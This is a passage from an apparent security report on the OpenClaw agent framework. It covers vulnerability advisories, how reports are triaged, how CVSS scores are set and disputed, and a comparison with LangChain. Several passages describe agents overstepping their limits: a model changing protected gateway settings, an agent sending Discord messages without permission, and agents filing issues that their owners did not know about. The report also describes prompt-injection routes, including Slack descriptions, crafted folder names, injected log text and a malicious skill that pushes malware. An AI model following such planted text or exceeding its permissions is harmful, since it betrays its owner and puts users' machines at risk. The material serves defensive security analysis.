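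Advisories can record prompt injection when a specific piece of code let untrusted text into the wrong place. In one case, OpenClaw copied descriptions of Slack channels into its base instructions to the model. In another, it inserted the name of the user's working folder into the prompt without removing special characters, so a carefully chosen folder name could act as an instruction. In a third, it stored messages that one agent sent to another as if the user had typed them, and the fix added a label showing where each message came from.

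Other cases appear under different headings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a flaw that let the model change protected gateway settings. The record explains the high rating by noting that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning OpenClaw should not rely on it to behave. But the official label is "missing authorization", which doesn't mention prompt injection.

GitLab's database lists a flaw that allowed an outsider to write text of their choice into OpenClaw's logs. If someone later asked an AI system to help read those logs, the system could follow that text as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues' classification puts this type of flaw under network and communication, not prompt handling, because developers fix it where the program writes the log.

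Prompt injection can also be the first step in an attack that uses other flaws. The February gateway attack starts when the attacker gets the model to make a tool call, but its advisories concern addresses and permissions.

Some attacks do not require a software flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill on ClawHub that claimed to provide financial data. Its instructions led the model to tell users that they first had to install another program, which was malware. Users ran the malware outside OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's command policy did not apply. The public report of this attack was an ordinary GitHub issue.

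The 2.3% therefore measures how often OpenClaw's maintainers disclosed a flaw in the code that prepares text for the model, not how often attackers try to manipulate the model or how often they succeed.

### What users and developers report

Public discussions can include problems that never become advisories. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analyses Reddit posts alongside 180 selected GitHub issues. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 forums between January and July, and used two language models to search them for possible security concerns. They read the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept 162.

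To check whether the models had discarded relevant posts, the researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no security concerns. The models probably did not miss a large share of relevant posts, but such posts were so rare that a sample of 200 could easily contain none by chance.

The researchers gave each post or issue one or more CWE labels, 521 in total:

| Category | Labels | Share |
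|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

Injection has a much larger share in this study than model context has in the advisories, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The study's injection category combines prompt injection, which Reddit users often mentioned, with ordinary failures to check input, which were more common in the GitHub issues. The study does not give a separate total for prompt injection.

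Reddit supplied 63% of the labels from fewer than half of the reports, because its posts received about two labels each while the GitHub issues received just over one. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether the problems were exploitable, and they describe their data as reports of concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Some posts repeated news, such as a warning about more than 900 exposed gateways, rather than describing the poster's own experience.

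The study is more useful for the kinds of harm it records. One user complained that OpenClaw had started sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another said that an agent had got stuck overnight and used about 2 million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours. Incidents like these may result from the user's settings or the model's decisions rather than a flaw that OpenClaw's developers could describe in an advisory.

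Reddit users also offered advice, and the researchers extracted 543 suggestions from it. The most common, at 27%, was to give the agent as little access as possible, for example with a GitHub token that can propose code changes but do nothing else. Another 17% recommended isolating the agent in a container or on a separate machine.

Access problems are the largest group both here and in OpenClawBench. The studies used different evidence, so their agreement is reasonably good support for the view that access control is OpenClaw's main weakness.

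### Comparison with LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain and LangGraph had similar flaws in 2026, but in different parts of their code. Check Point Research's *From SQLi to RCE* describes three flaws in the part of LangGraph that saves an agent's progress to a database as "checkpoints".

Two of the flaws were SQL injections or close equivalents, in which a program treats a user's input as part of a database query. One was in the code for the SQLite database and the other in the code for Redis. The third flaw was unsafe deserialization. LangGraph rebuilt Python objects from saved data without restricting their types, so loading a malicious checkpoint could run an attacker's code.

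According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026), an attacker can exploit the deserialization flaw only by altering the saved checkpoints, for example after breaking into the database. The SQLite flaw gives the attacker another way to interfere with what LangGraph reads from the database. The Hacker News (2026) lists the flaws' severity scores as 7.3 and 6.8 out of 10, so neither was critical by itself, but Check Point's researchers combined them to achieve remote code execution. As with OpenClaw's gateway, two less serious flaws produced a much more serious attack.

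LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but the attack works only if a team runs it on its own servers with SQLite and the application lets users control how it searches the saved history. LangChain's cloud service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. Check Point Research reports that LangChain has fixed all three flaws, but according to OSV's record, last modified in May, no patch was public yet.

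Cyera's *LangDrained* describes one critical and two high-severity flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. A path traversal exposed files, a deserialization flaw exposed secrets such as API keys, and an SQL injection exposed conversation history. The SQL injection may be the same one that Check Point described, so adding the two sets of findings together could count it twice. Cyera calls the three flaws "Classic AppSec bugs", meaning long-known mistakes in application security.

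These cases suggest that several of OpenClaw's problems also affect other agent frameworks. Both projects failed to keep data separate from instructions, whether in a shell command or a database query. Both let file paths reach locations that should have been restricted. In both, developers repeated a mistake across similar pieces of code, such as OpenClaw's chat adapters and LangGraph's database connectors.

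The differences mostly follow from what the software does. OpenClaw receives messages from people and has to determine which senders may give it commands, so many of its flaws concern identity and permission. Developers who use LangChain make those decisions themselves. SQL injection and unsafe deserialization were central to the LangGraph findings, but neither is among the classes with at least five advisories in OpenClawBench. This comparison includes only a few LangChain and LangGraph flaws, which security companies chose to publicize, so it is not a measure of how common each type is.

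Deserialization flaws also recurred in LangGraph. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-48775* describes a later one that could let an attacker run code when LangGraph loaded an altered checkpoint.

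## Who sends the reports and how maintainers sort them

Anyone can report a flaw in an open-source project, and the maintainers often know nothing about the person reporting it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, has dealt with well over a thousand vulnerability reports. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that most came from people who had never contacted the project before. Many used pseudonyms, and the reporters' experience ranged from almost none to several decades.

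### What reporters gain

OpenClaw has no budget for rewards, so its reporters mostly work for credit. A CVE record for a famous project gives an independent researcher proof of skill that an employer can look up, and it also serves as advertising for a security company. One of curl's vulnerability records credits the finder and the finder's company together, as "Joshua Rogers (Aisle Research)". The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported that researchers at DepthFirst had found an early OpenClaw flaw that let a malicious website steal a user's authentication token.

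AI companies can use such finds to show what their models can do. Anthropic scans open-source projects on its own machines and sends the results to the maintainers. In September one of its researchers, Luna Tong, reported a curl flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg ranked it among the worst curl flaws in a long time and called the report "awesome".

Companies that build on OpenClaw have a more direct interest in reporting flaws, because a fix protects their own products whether or not they get credit. Microsoft and NVIDIA have launched products based on it. According to OpenClaw, Tencent's internal security team has a direct channel for reporting flaws to the maintainers.

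Security work can also get a newcomer noticed. Vincent Koc told Cochran that Steinberger had ignored him, so he tried security work as another way to get Steinberger's attention. Koc is now OpenClaw's chief architect.

Steinberger complains, "The security industry rewards disclosure, not repair." Finders get the same credit with or without a fix, and higher severity ratings attract more attention. Reporters overstated severity before OpenClaw existed. In LWN's account of curl's bug bounty, they labelled every report critical.

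### What a report costs to check

Someone can use an AI model to produce a list of suspected flaws in a project's code, each with a fluent explanation, within hours. A maintainer still has to spend time reading each claim, finding the code and working out whether an attacker could reach it.

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* tried to measure the difference. The company sells rival software that watches applications as they run, so it had a reason to look for faults in scanners. Its staff asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check an application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings.

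Contrast Security estimated the cost of triaging the findings at about $128,000, assuming that an engineer who costs $72 an hour spends half an hour on each one. At the same rate, a team that read only the 1,000 findings rated high would spend $36,000, more than 100 times the price of the scan.

The company then ran three scanners on a different, 50,000-line application. One used a simple prompt, another used a team of specialised agents, and the third was Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial product. Together they produced 59 distinct findings, and all three agreed on only 3 of them, or 5%. That percentage exaggerates how inconsistent the scanners were, because the specialised agents reported only 8 findings, so all three could have agreed on at most 8 of the 59.

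The published counts don't quite add up either. The scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, or 63 in total, but 59 distinct findings, with 3 of them found three times, would require a total of at least 65.

When Contrast Security ran the simple scan three times on the same code, only 6 of about 35 distinct findings (17%) appeared every time, and about half appeared only once. With the more expensive Claude Opus, 25% appeared every time. Two people using the same tool can therefore send a project quite different lists, and someone who runs it again will probably have something new to report.

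Checking the findings with AI helped only partly. Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirmed 14.9% and left 57% unresolved. Security engineers then judged half of the remaining findings to be false positives.

The two best findings in the test were an authorization bypass and a flaw that exposed other users' records. The specialised agents and Claude Security found both, but the simple prompt missed them. Access control is also OpenClaw's main weakness, so a careful AI scan is well suited to finding its flaws. Years of security testing had already removed the easy flaws from the tested applications. A scanner should find more real flaws in a young, fast-growing program such as OpenClaw.

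If Contrast Security's figure of half an hour per report is about right, OpenClaw's 16.6 reports a day required more than eight hours of reading daily, including weekends, before anyone wrote a fix.

### Better reports, same shortage of time

Early in 2026 the usual complaint was about "slop", meaning confident machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg has seen practically no such reports at curl since the spring, although every report in recent months involved AI to some extent. He wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, 15 to 16% of curl's reports described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before AI tools had much effect.

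*The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. An accurate report also takes longer to deal with than an obviously false one, because someone has to fix the problem. SRLabs, a security company, points out that a finding reduces risk only after maintainers accept it, merge a fix and release it, and users install the release.

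In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the proposed fix for the last one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

Stenberg still complains that the reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and that AI models are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as human reporters often are too. But the reports usually include a working demonstration of the problem. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job, and now it takes a prompt or two.

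### Testing Steinberger's account

Steinberger described a similar load in his April talk, with less sympathy for the reporters. The notes *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw* record his rule of thumb: "The higher they scream how critical it is, the more likely it's slop." According to AI Engineer, he said that many reports looked machine-written, but people still had to inspect them carefully because automated systems could not settle every case. He also said that reports rarely came with a useful fix, that rushed fixes could break the product, and that volunteers alone could not cope.

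His figures allow a rough test of that rule. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, he gave separate numbers for reports rated critical, so subtracting them from the totals gives the results for the rest.

| Reports from 10 January to 30 April | Total | Published | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) |

Reports rated critical were less than a third as likely as other reports to lead to a published advisory. Part of this difference may arise because maintainers can change a report's severity while they work on it. If they lower the rating of a genuine flaw from critical to high before publishing it, it is counted with the other reports, while a false report keeps the rating its sender chose. Using each report's original rating would make the comparison more reliable.

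OpenClaw's maintainers published 41% of the reports they received, more than twice curl's share of confirmed vulnerabilities, so the totals do not support the idea that most of the reports were worthless. An "invalid" report is also not necessarily false, because OpenClaw's rules let maintainers close reports that are incomplete, repeat an earlier report or concern a risk the project does not cover. Steinberger did not break the 746 closed reports down by reason. Outsiders cannot check them because closed reports on GitHub normally stay private, whereas curl makes its closed reports public.

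There is less evidence about how often reports include a usable fix. Steinberger gave no count. At curl, a few of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but the maintainers more often had to work out the fix themselves.

His warning about rushed fixes is easier to believe because it reflects badly on his own project. He acknowledged that OpenClaw had accepted regressions (features that stopped working) to release security changes quickly. MyClaw's *OpenSource Security Alarm*, a newsletter from a company that hosts OpenClaw, also mentions the "painful regressions users keep feeling".

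### How OpenClaw decides what counts

Steinberger wrote that the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", meaning a written standard for separating real flaws from OpenClaw's intended behavior. Some people who submitted reports had argued that the agent has a remote code execution flaw because it runs commands. By that reasoning, the whole product would be a vulnerability.

OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, which sets that standard, treats anyone who has logged in to a gateway as a trusted operator with full authority over it. A gateway keeps conversations apart for convenience, not to protect operators from one another. People who do not trust each other are supposed to run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

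Several kinds of report fail because of this trust model:

- one operator can read another's chat history on a shared gateway;
- a permitted sender uses a command to write a file anywhere on the host;
- someone who can already edit OpenClaw's folder plants false information in the agent's memory files;
- an installed plugin reads private files or runs commands;
- an option with "dangerous" in its name turns off a protection.

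According to another copy of OpenClaw's policy, a report about a plugin can still succeed if it shows that the plugin loaded without permission or escaped a restriction. Showing that a plugin the owner chose to install is malicious is not enough.

Maintainers give low priority to any report without steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of the harm and advice on fixing it. For the fastest response, a reporter should give the exact file, function and lines, test the flaw on a current version, and explain which documented boundary it crosses and why none of the exclusions applies. Maintainers may close a report as invalid if it leaves these out.

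Reporters should search for earlier advisories and list any likely duplicates. When several people report the same flaw, the maintainers keep the earliest good report and may close the others. They can therefore close a vague report in favor of a better one sent later, which gives reporters some reason to prepare their reports carefully.

The list of exclusions in OpenClaw's policy grew quickly, from three on 8 February to ten in a later version. But the later version also narrowed the exclusion of prompt injection, so not every change made flaws harder to report.

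### Whether the rules hide real risk

Critics can fairly object that a risk remains even if a project declares it out of scope. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warns that OpenClaw stores text from web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in its memory in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one.

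OpenClaw's policy excludes attacks on memory files on the grounds that anyone who can edit them already controls the machine. But a web page's author can add text to those files without access to the machine if the agent saves the page's text to memory. Maintainers could also reject a report of that attack under the rule on prompt injection, because the attacker has not bypassed any protection that OpenClaw recognises.

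The exclusion for internet exposure also covers a common setup. Scans in early 2026 found tens of thousands of installations that anyone could reach online, even though the policy advises against this and describes OpenClaw as "not hardened for public exposure". The policy also excludes any use that the documentation recommends against. The maintainers write the documentation, so they can widen this exclusion at any time.

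The maintainers can reasonably reply that excluding a kind of report doesn't prevent them from fixing the problem, and the policy allows some such fixes as extra protection. Steinberger wrote that most of the project's security work dealt with multi-user threats that most people never face, and that it left ordinary users with fewer features. Under the trust model, a flaw inside a single user's installation can still count as serious. According to OSV, the flaw that let the model change protected gateway settings received a high rating even though only the owner's sessions could trigger it.

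The dispute became public over *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. The paper later acknowledged that the guardrails had been off.

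His objection is only partly right. Administrator rights are not the default, and the project does not support sharing an agent with strangers. But according to OpenClaw's policy, the sandbox is off by default and commands run directly on the host, so at least that part of the experiment matched an ordinary installation.

The exclusion for people who share a gateway matters more as companies adopt the program, because staff who share an agent may not all be allowed to see the same information.

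### More people for OpenClaw

OpenClaw responded mainly by finding more people. By April, engineers from NVIDIA and other companies were helping review reports and strengthen the code. Tencent later supplied full-time maintainers for security and stability. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had shown that exposed installations leaked keys and chat histories, took charge of security and trust.

By early August the OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, had announced its first full-time team. It named ten people, six of them engineers. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, still makes the main technical decisions.

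OpenClaw has not published how long it takes to assess a report, so we can't directly measure how much these people helped. At the end of April, however, only 28 of the 1,309 reports were undecided, less than four days' worth at the rate they were then arriving. The maintainers were clearly under strain, but by that point they were keeping up with the sorting. The fall in new reports must also have helped.

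The project also automated some of the work. A tool called ClawSweeper sorts public issues and proposed code changes, and scanners check new code before maintainers merge it. Automatic screening on ClawHub also added work. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals from skill authors whose work the screening had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

### Automatic closing at Pi

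Pi, the agent toolkit that OpenClaw is built on, tried a stricter approach. Its creator, Mario Zechner, was receiving 30 to 50 AI-generated issues a day in spring 2026, according to MyClaw. From 2 to 13 April, while he focused on rebuilding Pi's internals, the project automatically closed issues and code changes from anyone he had not approved, as Zechner (2026) announced in *Pi Monorepo*. This later became the normal rule for new contributors, although Pi's maintainers promise to review the closed items every day.

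*Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) reports the system's results over 90 days. Outsiders submitted 3,145 issues and code changes, and the system closed 2,504 of them, or about 28 a day. The maintainers reopened 17%. If issues that led to a fix without being reopened also count as useful, the share rises to 26%. The maintainers eventually merged only 60 of the 714 closed code changes, or 8%.

The closed submissions were ordinary bug reports and code changes, not private vulnerability reports. About a quarter had some value, which a project would lose by ignoring unknown contributors. Pi's maintainers still have to look at every closed submission to find that quarter, so automatic closing mainly saves them from answering the rest. Ronacher gives no figures from before the change, so there is no way to tell whether the rule discouraged poor submissions.

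Ronacher found that some low-quality issues came from OpenClaw installations, and that some owners had not realised their agents were filing them. Zechner gives such submissions lower priority, according to an overview of a talk he gave.

Ronacher also describes a problem that affects any project using AI for triage. When he asks Pi to look into an issue, a confident but wrong diagnosis in it can lead the model to investigate the wrong cause. Pi's standard instructions tell the model not to trust the reporter's analysis, but this does not fully prevent the problem. He would rather reports contained only the command someone ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

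### Curl's changes

Curl's maintainers tried several remedies before they stopped paying for reports. They asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They banned offenders, who could return the next day under new names. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

Curl's bug bounty ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, described ending it as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Curl also moved its private reports from HackerOne, a commercial reporting service, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called that move a mistake, and reports went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

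False reports then almost disappeared, and better AI models are a more likely reason than the end of the bounty. In an informal poll, maintainers of Firefox, Git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they were also getting more and better reports, and curl's bounty cannot have affected those projects. The total number of reports to curl also kept rising after the bounty ended, so most reporters evidently had other reasons to send them.

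curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. Only one person emailed Stenberg despite the notice, and he ignored the message. The maintainers were immediately relieved and went back to neglected work, and several other projects took similar breaks. The pause reduced the work only briefly. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, up from nine in the previous release, and Stenberg (2026) had announced the 22 beforehand in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

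Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of its submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Attackers can also read the public reports, which gives them some time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk because the flaws are minor and the maintainers can no longer handle them all in private.

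He considered refusing all low-severity reports, but if curl declines to give a genuine vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can assign one. The maintainers have instead raised the standard for calling something a vulnerability, and now treat flaws that are very unlikely to affect a real user as ordinary bugs.

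## How severity scores are set and why they are disputed

Most severity scores for OpenClaw's flaws use CVSS, the 0-to-10 system maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. People usually quote the base score, which describes a flaw in general terms. It leaves out how many people use the affected feature, whether attackers are interested in it and how a particular owner has set up the software. OpenClaw's maintainers and the people who score its flaws disagree mainly about how much these omissions matter.

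### The CVSS 3.1 formula

To score a flaw under version 3.1, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. For seven of them, each value has a numerical weight, and the eighth, scope, changes the formula.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
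| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own area of control | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much the attacker can read, alter or disrupt | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

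If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the analyst uses a slightly different impact formula, lowers the score by less when the attacker needs an account, and multiplies the total by 1.08. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

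The first kind of serious damage adds the most to the impact score. If an attacker can read everything but change nothing, the score is 3.60. It rises to 5.18 if the attacker can also alter everything, but only to 5.87 if they can shut the system down as well.

### Three scores for one archive flaw

CVE-2026-28453 let a crafted archive write files outside the folder where OpenClaw was unpacking it. VulnCheck's score of 7.5 assumes a remote attacker who needs no account or help from the user, and who can read data but not alter it. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Their sum is just under 7.5 and is rounded up.

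The table shows how the score changes with the assumptions. The first and fifth rows are the CVSS 3.1 scores published by VulnCheck and the NVD, and the other rows apply the same formula.

| Assumed attacker | Assumed damage | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, no account | Reads data | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) |
| Remote, low-privilege account | Reads data | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) |
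| Local access, no account | Reads data | 3.60 | 2.52 | 6.2 (medium) |
| Remote, no account | Reads and alters data | 5.18 | 3.89 | 9.1 (critical) |
| Remote, no account | Reads, alters and disrupts | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 (critical) |
| Local access, user must act | Reads and alters data | 5.18 | 1.83 | 7.1 (high) |

VulnCheck's mistake about the kind of damage does not by itself change the score. Confidentiality and integrity have the same weight, so a flaw that could only alter data would also score 7.5. According to the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker*, VulnCheck made the same choice for CVE-2026-28462, which also wrote files to the wrong place but was rated as high damage to confidentiality and none to integrity.

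The GCVE record for the archive flaw contains a third score, 8.3, which VulnCheck calculated under CVSS 4.0. It assumes instead that the attack is local, that the user must take an active step, and that the attacker can both read and alter data. The last row of the table shows what score those assumptions would give under version 3.1. Those assumptions describe the flaw better than either published 3.1 score does, since someone has to get OpenClaw to unpack the archive. A company that acts quickly only on critical flaws would do so here if it relied on the NVD's score, but not if it relied on either of VulnCheck's.

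### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, replaces the earlier formula with a lookup table. Experts compared groups of similar metric combinations and ranked them by severity. The calculator finds the group a flaw belongs to, then adjusts the score within that group.

The metrics have also changed. Analysts now rate the effort needed to defeat a protection separately from conditions that must be present, such as an unusual setting. They distinguish attacks that only need a user to open a page from those that need the user to take a deliberate step. They also rate damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately, which replaces the scope metric. This suits agent frameworks because an intruder can use an agent's access to reach other machines and accounts. VulnCheck used the new ratings for a gateway flaw, CVE-2026-28466, to record high damage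 to both the gateway and connected machines.

The same facts can produce a higher score under the new version. GCVE's *CVE-2026-29609* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker exhaust OpenClaw's memory by sending it an oversized file. VulnCheck made the same assumptions under both versions: the attacker is remote, needs no account or user action, and damages only availability. The flaw scored 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0.

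People therefore need to know which version each score uses before they compare two scores. In Segal and colleagues' comparison sample of 13,199 GitHub advisories, 26.5% had only a version 4.0 score. Lists such as the OpenClaw tracker put scores from both versions in one column.

### Who sets the score

A reporter can propose a severity, but the maintainers choose the one in the project's advisory. GitHub's staff can change it in the company's central database. These ratings don't have to match the scores that the numbering authority and the NVD give the CVE record. The NVD may also not add a score. NVD's *CVE-2026-33577 Detail* lists VulnCheck's 8.6 with a note that the NVD has not yet provided an assessment.

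OpenClaw's maintainers have tended to choose lower ratings than outside scorers. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, studied the first 190 advisories and reported that the only critical one in the set concerned the container boundary. (Elsewhere they mention a second, about installing plugins.) Three other flaws in the same set later received critical scores in their CVE records:

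- the shortened command options that got past the list of approved programs (9.9);
- the gateway flaw that let a logged-in attacker bypass command approval (9.4);
- the Nextcloud Talk adapter that accepted display names as proof of identity (9.3).

The maintainers must have rated all three as high or lower at the time.

Scores for similar flaws also differ. The naming mistake scored 9.3 in Nextcloud Talk, while the tracker lists the Telegram adapter's version at 6.9 and the Matrix adapter's at 6.3, both medium. The effect is much the same in all three, although a Telegram attacker has to wait for a username to become free. The 9.3 is based on the assumption that the impostor gains complete control of the system, but whether that happens depends on what the owner lets the agent do.

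The mix of severities depends on who sets the ratings. By the time of Steinberger's April talk, OpenClaw had received 1,142 reports, of which 99, or about 9%, were marked critical. The best breakdown of published advisories comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the ratings set by OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers.

| Group | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 OpenClaw advisories published by 15 May | 2.7% | 30.0% | 56.1% | 11.2% |
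| 81 OpenClaw CVE records in the tracker on 11 March | 8.6% | 53.1% | 35.8% | 2.5% |
| 13,199 GitHub advisories from all projects | 10.9% | 39.4% | 41.5% | 8.2% |

The share marked critical was about three times as high among the reports as among the advisories. This gap does not measure how much reporters exaggerated, because only the reports include false claims and duplicates, and the advisories cover a period about a month longer.

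The CVE records have much higher severity ratings than the advisories, partly because outside scorers rated many of them and many were scored under CVSS version 4.0. The tracker's records are also from the early months, and researchers may have sought CVE numbers for the worst flaws first. OpenClaw's share of critical flaws is much smaller than that of GitHub projects in general by the maintainers' ratings, but about average by the outside ratings.

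### Who counts as an attacker

If the attacker needed an account, the archive flaw's score would fall only from 7.5 to 6.5. That small drop makes sense for an online shop, where anyone can register. On a personal agent, the only account may belong to the owner, who can already read every file on the machine. In that case, only someone who had stolen the owner's access could carry out the attack.

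OpenClaw's rules follow this reasoning and treat anyone logged in to a gateway as trusted, but its advisories don't always lower the severity to match. One advisory in GitLab's database describes a flaw that let a logged-in user read any file on the gateway's machine through the browser tool. It keeps the rating at high because of the damage, "even though exploitation requires authenticated access". A similar file-reading flaw in the gateway's canvas feature also requires a login, but GCVE (2026) lists its score as 6.5, or medium.

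A later flaw affected how OpenClaw displayed very long commands for approval. According to GitLab, it scored 8.0, even though the advisory says it did not change OpenClaw's "local-first trust model" or let anyone run commands without a login. The score assumes that a low-privilege user tricks someone into approving a harmful command, which cannot happen if the owner is the only user.

There are two good replies to the maintainers. First, companies may share a gateway among staff with different levels of access. Second, even if the owner is the only user, an outsider who gets the model to follow instructions hidden in an email can act through the owner's session without logging in. An analyst who rates the attack as requiring an account may therefore describe the software correctly but understate how easily an outsider could carry it out.

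The right score depends on whether the analyst treats the model as an extension of the owner or as something an attacker might control, and CVSS has no metric for this choice.

### The permission flaw that almost reached 10

In his April talk, Steinberger argued against CVSS by citing a permission flaw rated at the maximum severity. According to AI Engineer, he said that the flaw involved devices with reduced permissions, which hardly anyone used, and that most users either have access to the gateway or do not.

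The summary does not name the flaw. CVE-2026-33579 is the most likely match, because it became public on 31 March and received a higher score just before the talk. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another candidate with the same final scores. Neither reached 10, but both reached 9.9, the highest score version 3.1 allows for a flaw that requires an account.

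OpenClaw can limit a device to some of an administrator's permissions. An existing device with the right to pair others can approve a new device's request to connect. Before version 2026.3.28, the chat command for approving devices did not check whether the approver had the permissions the new device requested. Someone who could pair devices but was not an administrator could therefore approve a new device with administrator permissions.

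The score changed several times within a week:

1. VulnCheck first gave the flaw 8.6 under version 4.0, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026). It assumed that an attacker with a low-privilege account could read and alter data but not disrupt the system.
2. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33579* lists 8.1, which is what the 3.1 formula gives for the same assumptions.
3. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) shows a 3.1 score of 9.8, which assumes that the attacker needs no account. This contradicts the record's own description of an attacker with pairing privileges.
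4. After an update on 6 April, Tenable's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) lists 9.9 under version 3.1 and 9.4 under version 4.0. The 9.9 comes from VulnCheck, as AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-33579 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) records.

The final score again includes the account requirement, but it is also based on the assumption that the damage spreads to other systems. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33579*, from Croatia's national security team, gives an impact of 6.0 and an exploitability of 3.1. Multiplying their sum by 1.08 gives 9.83, which rounds up to 9.9. Over the series of scores, the rating rose from high to critical although the flaw had not changed.

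Steinberger also responded in *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. He acknowledged the bug and said it came from an incomplete fix. An earlier change had added the permission check to one way of approving devices, but the chat command reached the same approval code through a different path. When information about the person's permissions was missing, the code let the request through. But he stressed that an attacker already needed gateway access and permission to send commands.

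The assumption about damage is reasonable, because an attacker who became a gateway administrator could run commands on connected machines. Steinberger's argument is stronger on who could carry out the attack. The flaw poses no risk to owners who have never given anyone limited access, and that is probably the case for most personal installations.

He gave no evidence for his claim that almost nobody used limited access. By his own account, any authorized person who could send the pairing command could exploit the flaw, which could include a colleague in a shared chat. OpenClaw's developers had also built the separate permission levels, so a team could reasonably expect them to work. A high or critical rating was a fair warning for such a team.

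### CVE-2026-25253 and the Belgian warning

The other dispute concerns a flaw that attackers could use even against someone who was the only user of their OpenClaw installation. OpenClaw's web control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without the user's confirmation, and sent it the user's access token.

If an attacker put their own server's address in such a link and persuaded the user to click it, the page would send the token to the attacker. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that the attacker could use the token to take full control of OpenClaw and run any code on the machine. According to Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* (2026), the depthfirst researcher who found the flaw combined two findings to run code.

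The flaw scored 8.8, but would have scored 9.8 if the victim had not needed to click a link. It closely resembles the February gateway attack, in which a tool call supplied the hostile address. Suwansathit and colleagues cite the link flaw's advisory when describing the tool-call attack, but the tracker lists the two flaws separately, with different CVE numbers.

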